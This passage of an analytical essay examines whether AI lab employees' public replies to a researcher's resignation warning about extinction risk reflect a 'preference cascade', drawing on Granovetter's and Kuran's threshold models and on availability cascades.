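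Attention can make up for part of a sacrifice. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by September 13, according to paddo, and a person with that audience can probably get a book contract, paid talks or a job in advocacy. But Coxon had little reason to expect so many views, since Leike's thread had reached about 6 million and Sharma's letter about 1 million. Lambert thought nobody involved knew how widely the posts would spread.

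Coxon did plan for publicity. Paddo reports that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive article quoting him, 18 minutes before he posted, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Lambert suspected that Coxon had asked advocacy groups for help beforehand. Kokotajlo also appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast that day, which made it all look more like a campaign. Lambert considered this normal practice for someone with a message. The planning shows that Coxon wanted people to hear him, which is equally true of sincere and insincere speakers.

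A researcher's new employer matters most when it benefits from the researcher's criticism of the old one. Leike's criticism of OpenAI was convenient for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for researchers who care about safety. Coxon had no new AI employer to please if he was leaving the industry, and readers can check later whether he did. He also conceded that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, which is some evidence against a grudge because an angry former employee would be less likely to volunteer it.

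None of this shows whether sincere people are right. Lambert accepted that Coxon was acting in good faith, but thought that working at a frontier company, especially Anthropic, could distort a person's forecasts. He described a "religious energy" among the staff. If he is right about the culture, Coxon gave up his shares for a belief he held partly because of where he worked. Lambert also considered complete human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. Anthropic's staff could answer that they, unlike him, see unreleased models. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the industry, told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone.

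### Whether one statement makes the next easier

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a model in which each person joins a collective action once the number of others who have joined reaches that person's threshold. He used the example of a riot, but the model also works for public speech.

Suppose ten researchers at Ruth's company all privately put the risk above 10 percent. One will say so whatever the others do, so her threshold is 0. The next will speak once one colleague has, the next once two have, and so on up to 9. The first statement prompts the second, those two prompt the third, and eventually all ten speak.

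If the second person's threshold is raised from 1 to 2, the first researcher still speaks, but nobody else has a threshold of 1, so the other nine stay silent. The two groups hold identical private views and differ only slightly in one person's threshold, but an outsider would hear ten alarmed researchers in the first group and what sounds like a single eccentric in the second.

Timur Kuran used a similar model to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the people who take part. In his version, a person's threshold falls when hiding her view bothers her more or when she expects less punishment for revealing it. Other people can't observe either change. A regime can therefore look stable until one small protest brings out thousands of people who had concealed their opposition.

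Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies to Coxon a "preference cascade," and paddo agreed. On that reading, many staff had been hiding their fear, Coxon's resignation made it safer to speak, and each reply encouraged the next. The speed of the replies fits this account, as does the fact that some employees had previously voiced concern anonymously. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous alignment researcher at a major lab gave a 25 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and an 85 percent chance of permanent disempowerment.

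The model also requires that the people who replied had been silent before, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Hubinger had already published his worry, so Coxon can't have lowered his threshold for expressing it, though Coxon may have prompted him to attach a number. Marks had signed the July letter with hundreds of colleagues, so if he needed company before speaking, he already had it. Amodei had given his 25 percent figure a year earlier. Steele fits the model better, but she wrote that she "also" thinks the industry should slow down, and she may have said the same thing many times before to a smaller audience.

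A large cascade should also reach people with more to lose, such as junior staff and those outside safety teams. The best-known replies came from team leaders and safety researchers, who could already discuss extinction as part of their jobs. There were only a handful of named replies, compared with more than 1,100 signatures on the mild letter in July, though signing such a letter is easier than writing about human extinction in one's own words.

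Speaking out didn't clearly become less risky afterwards either. David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, called for a pause in Anthropic's share offering until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. His call gave the company's shareholders a new reason to resent such posts. The three safety researchers OpenAI fired that autumn also thought their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

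Pressure from above may have quieted executives too. Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's essay, Altman within hours. President Trump then called the premise a "sick conspiracy," and by September 17 neither Altman nor Musk had defended his position again. A few days of silence prove little, but threshold models can explain people falling silent one after another as well as speaking up.

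The public's reaction looks more like a cascade than the researchers' replies do. Lichtenberg applied the concept of an availability cascade, from Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it and so repeat it more. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones, so 169 million views don't make Coxon more credible than Hinton or Sharma. Lichtenberg also noted that Americans had turned against data centers during 2026 and were more willing to hear bad news about AI. Leike had posted before that change, and Sharma just as it was beginning.

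The replies are therefore better evidence of new attention than of earlier silence. They do show that at least a few current staff will endorse a colleague's warning under their own names during preparations for a share offering, but they can't show how many others had kept quiet until then.

A researcher could investigate this by listing every current employee who supported Coxon in the following week and checking what each had said publicly in the previous year. Some would have made the same claim before, some a weaker one, and some none. Those who had said nothing may have been afraid, or may never have had an occasion to comment. The researcher could ask each of them confidentially, "Would you have posted this the day before Coxon resigned, and if not, why?"
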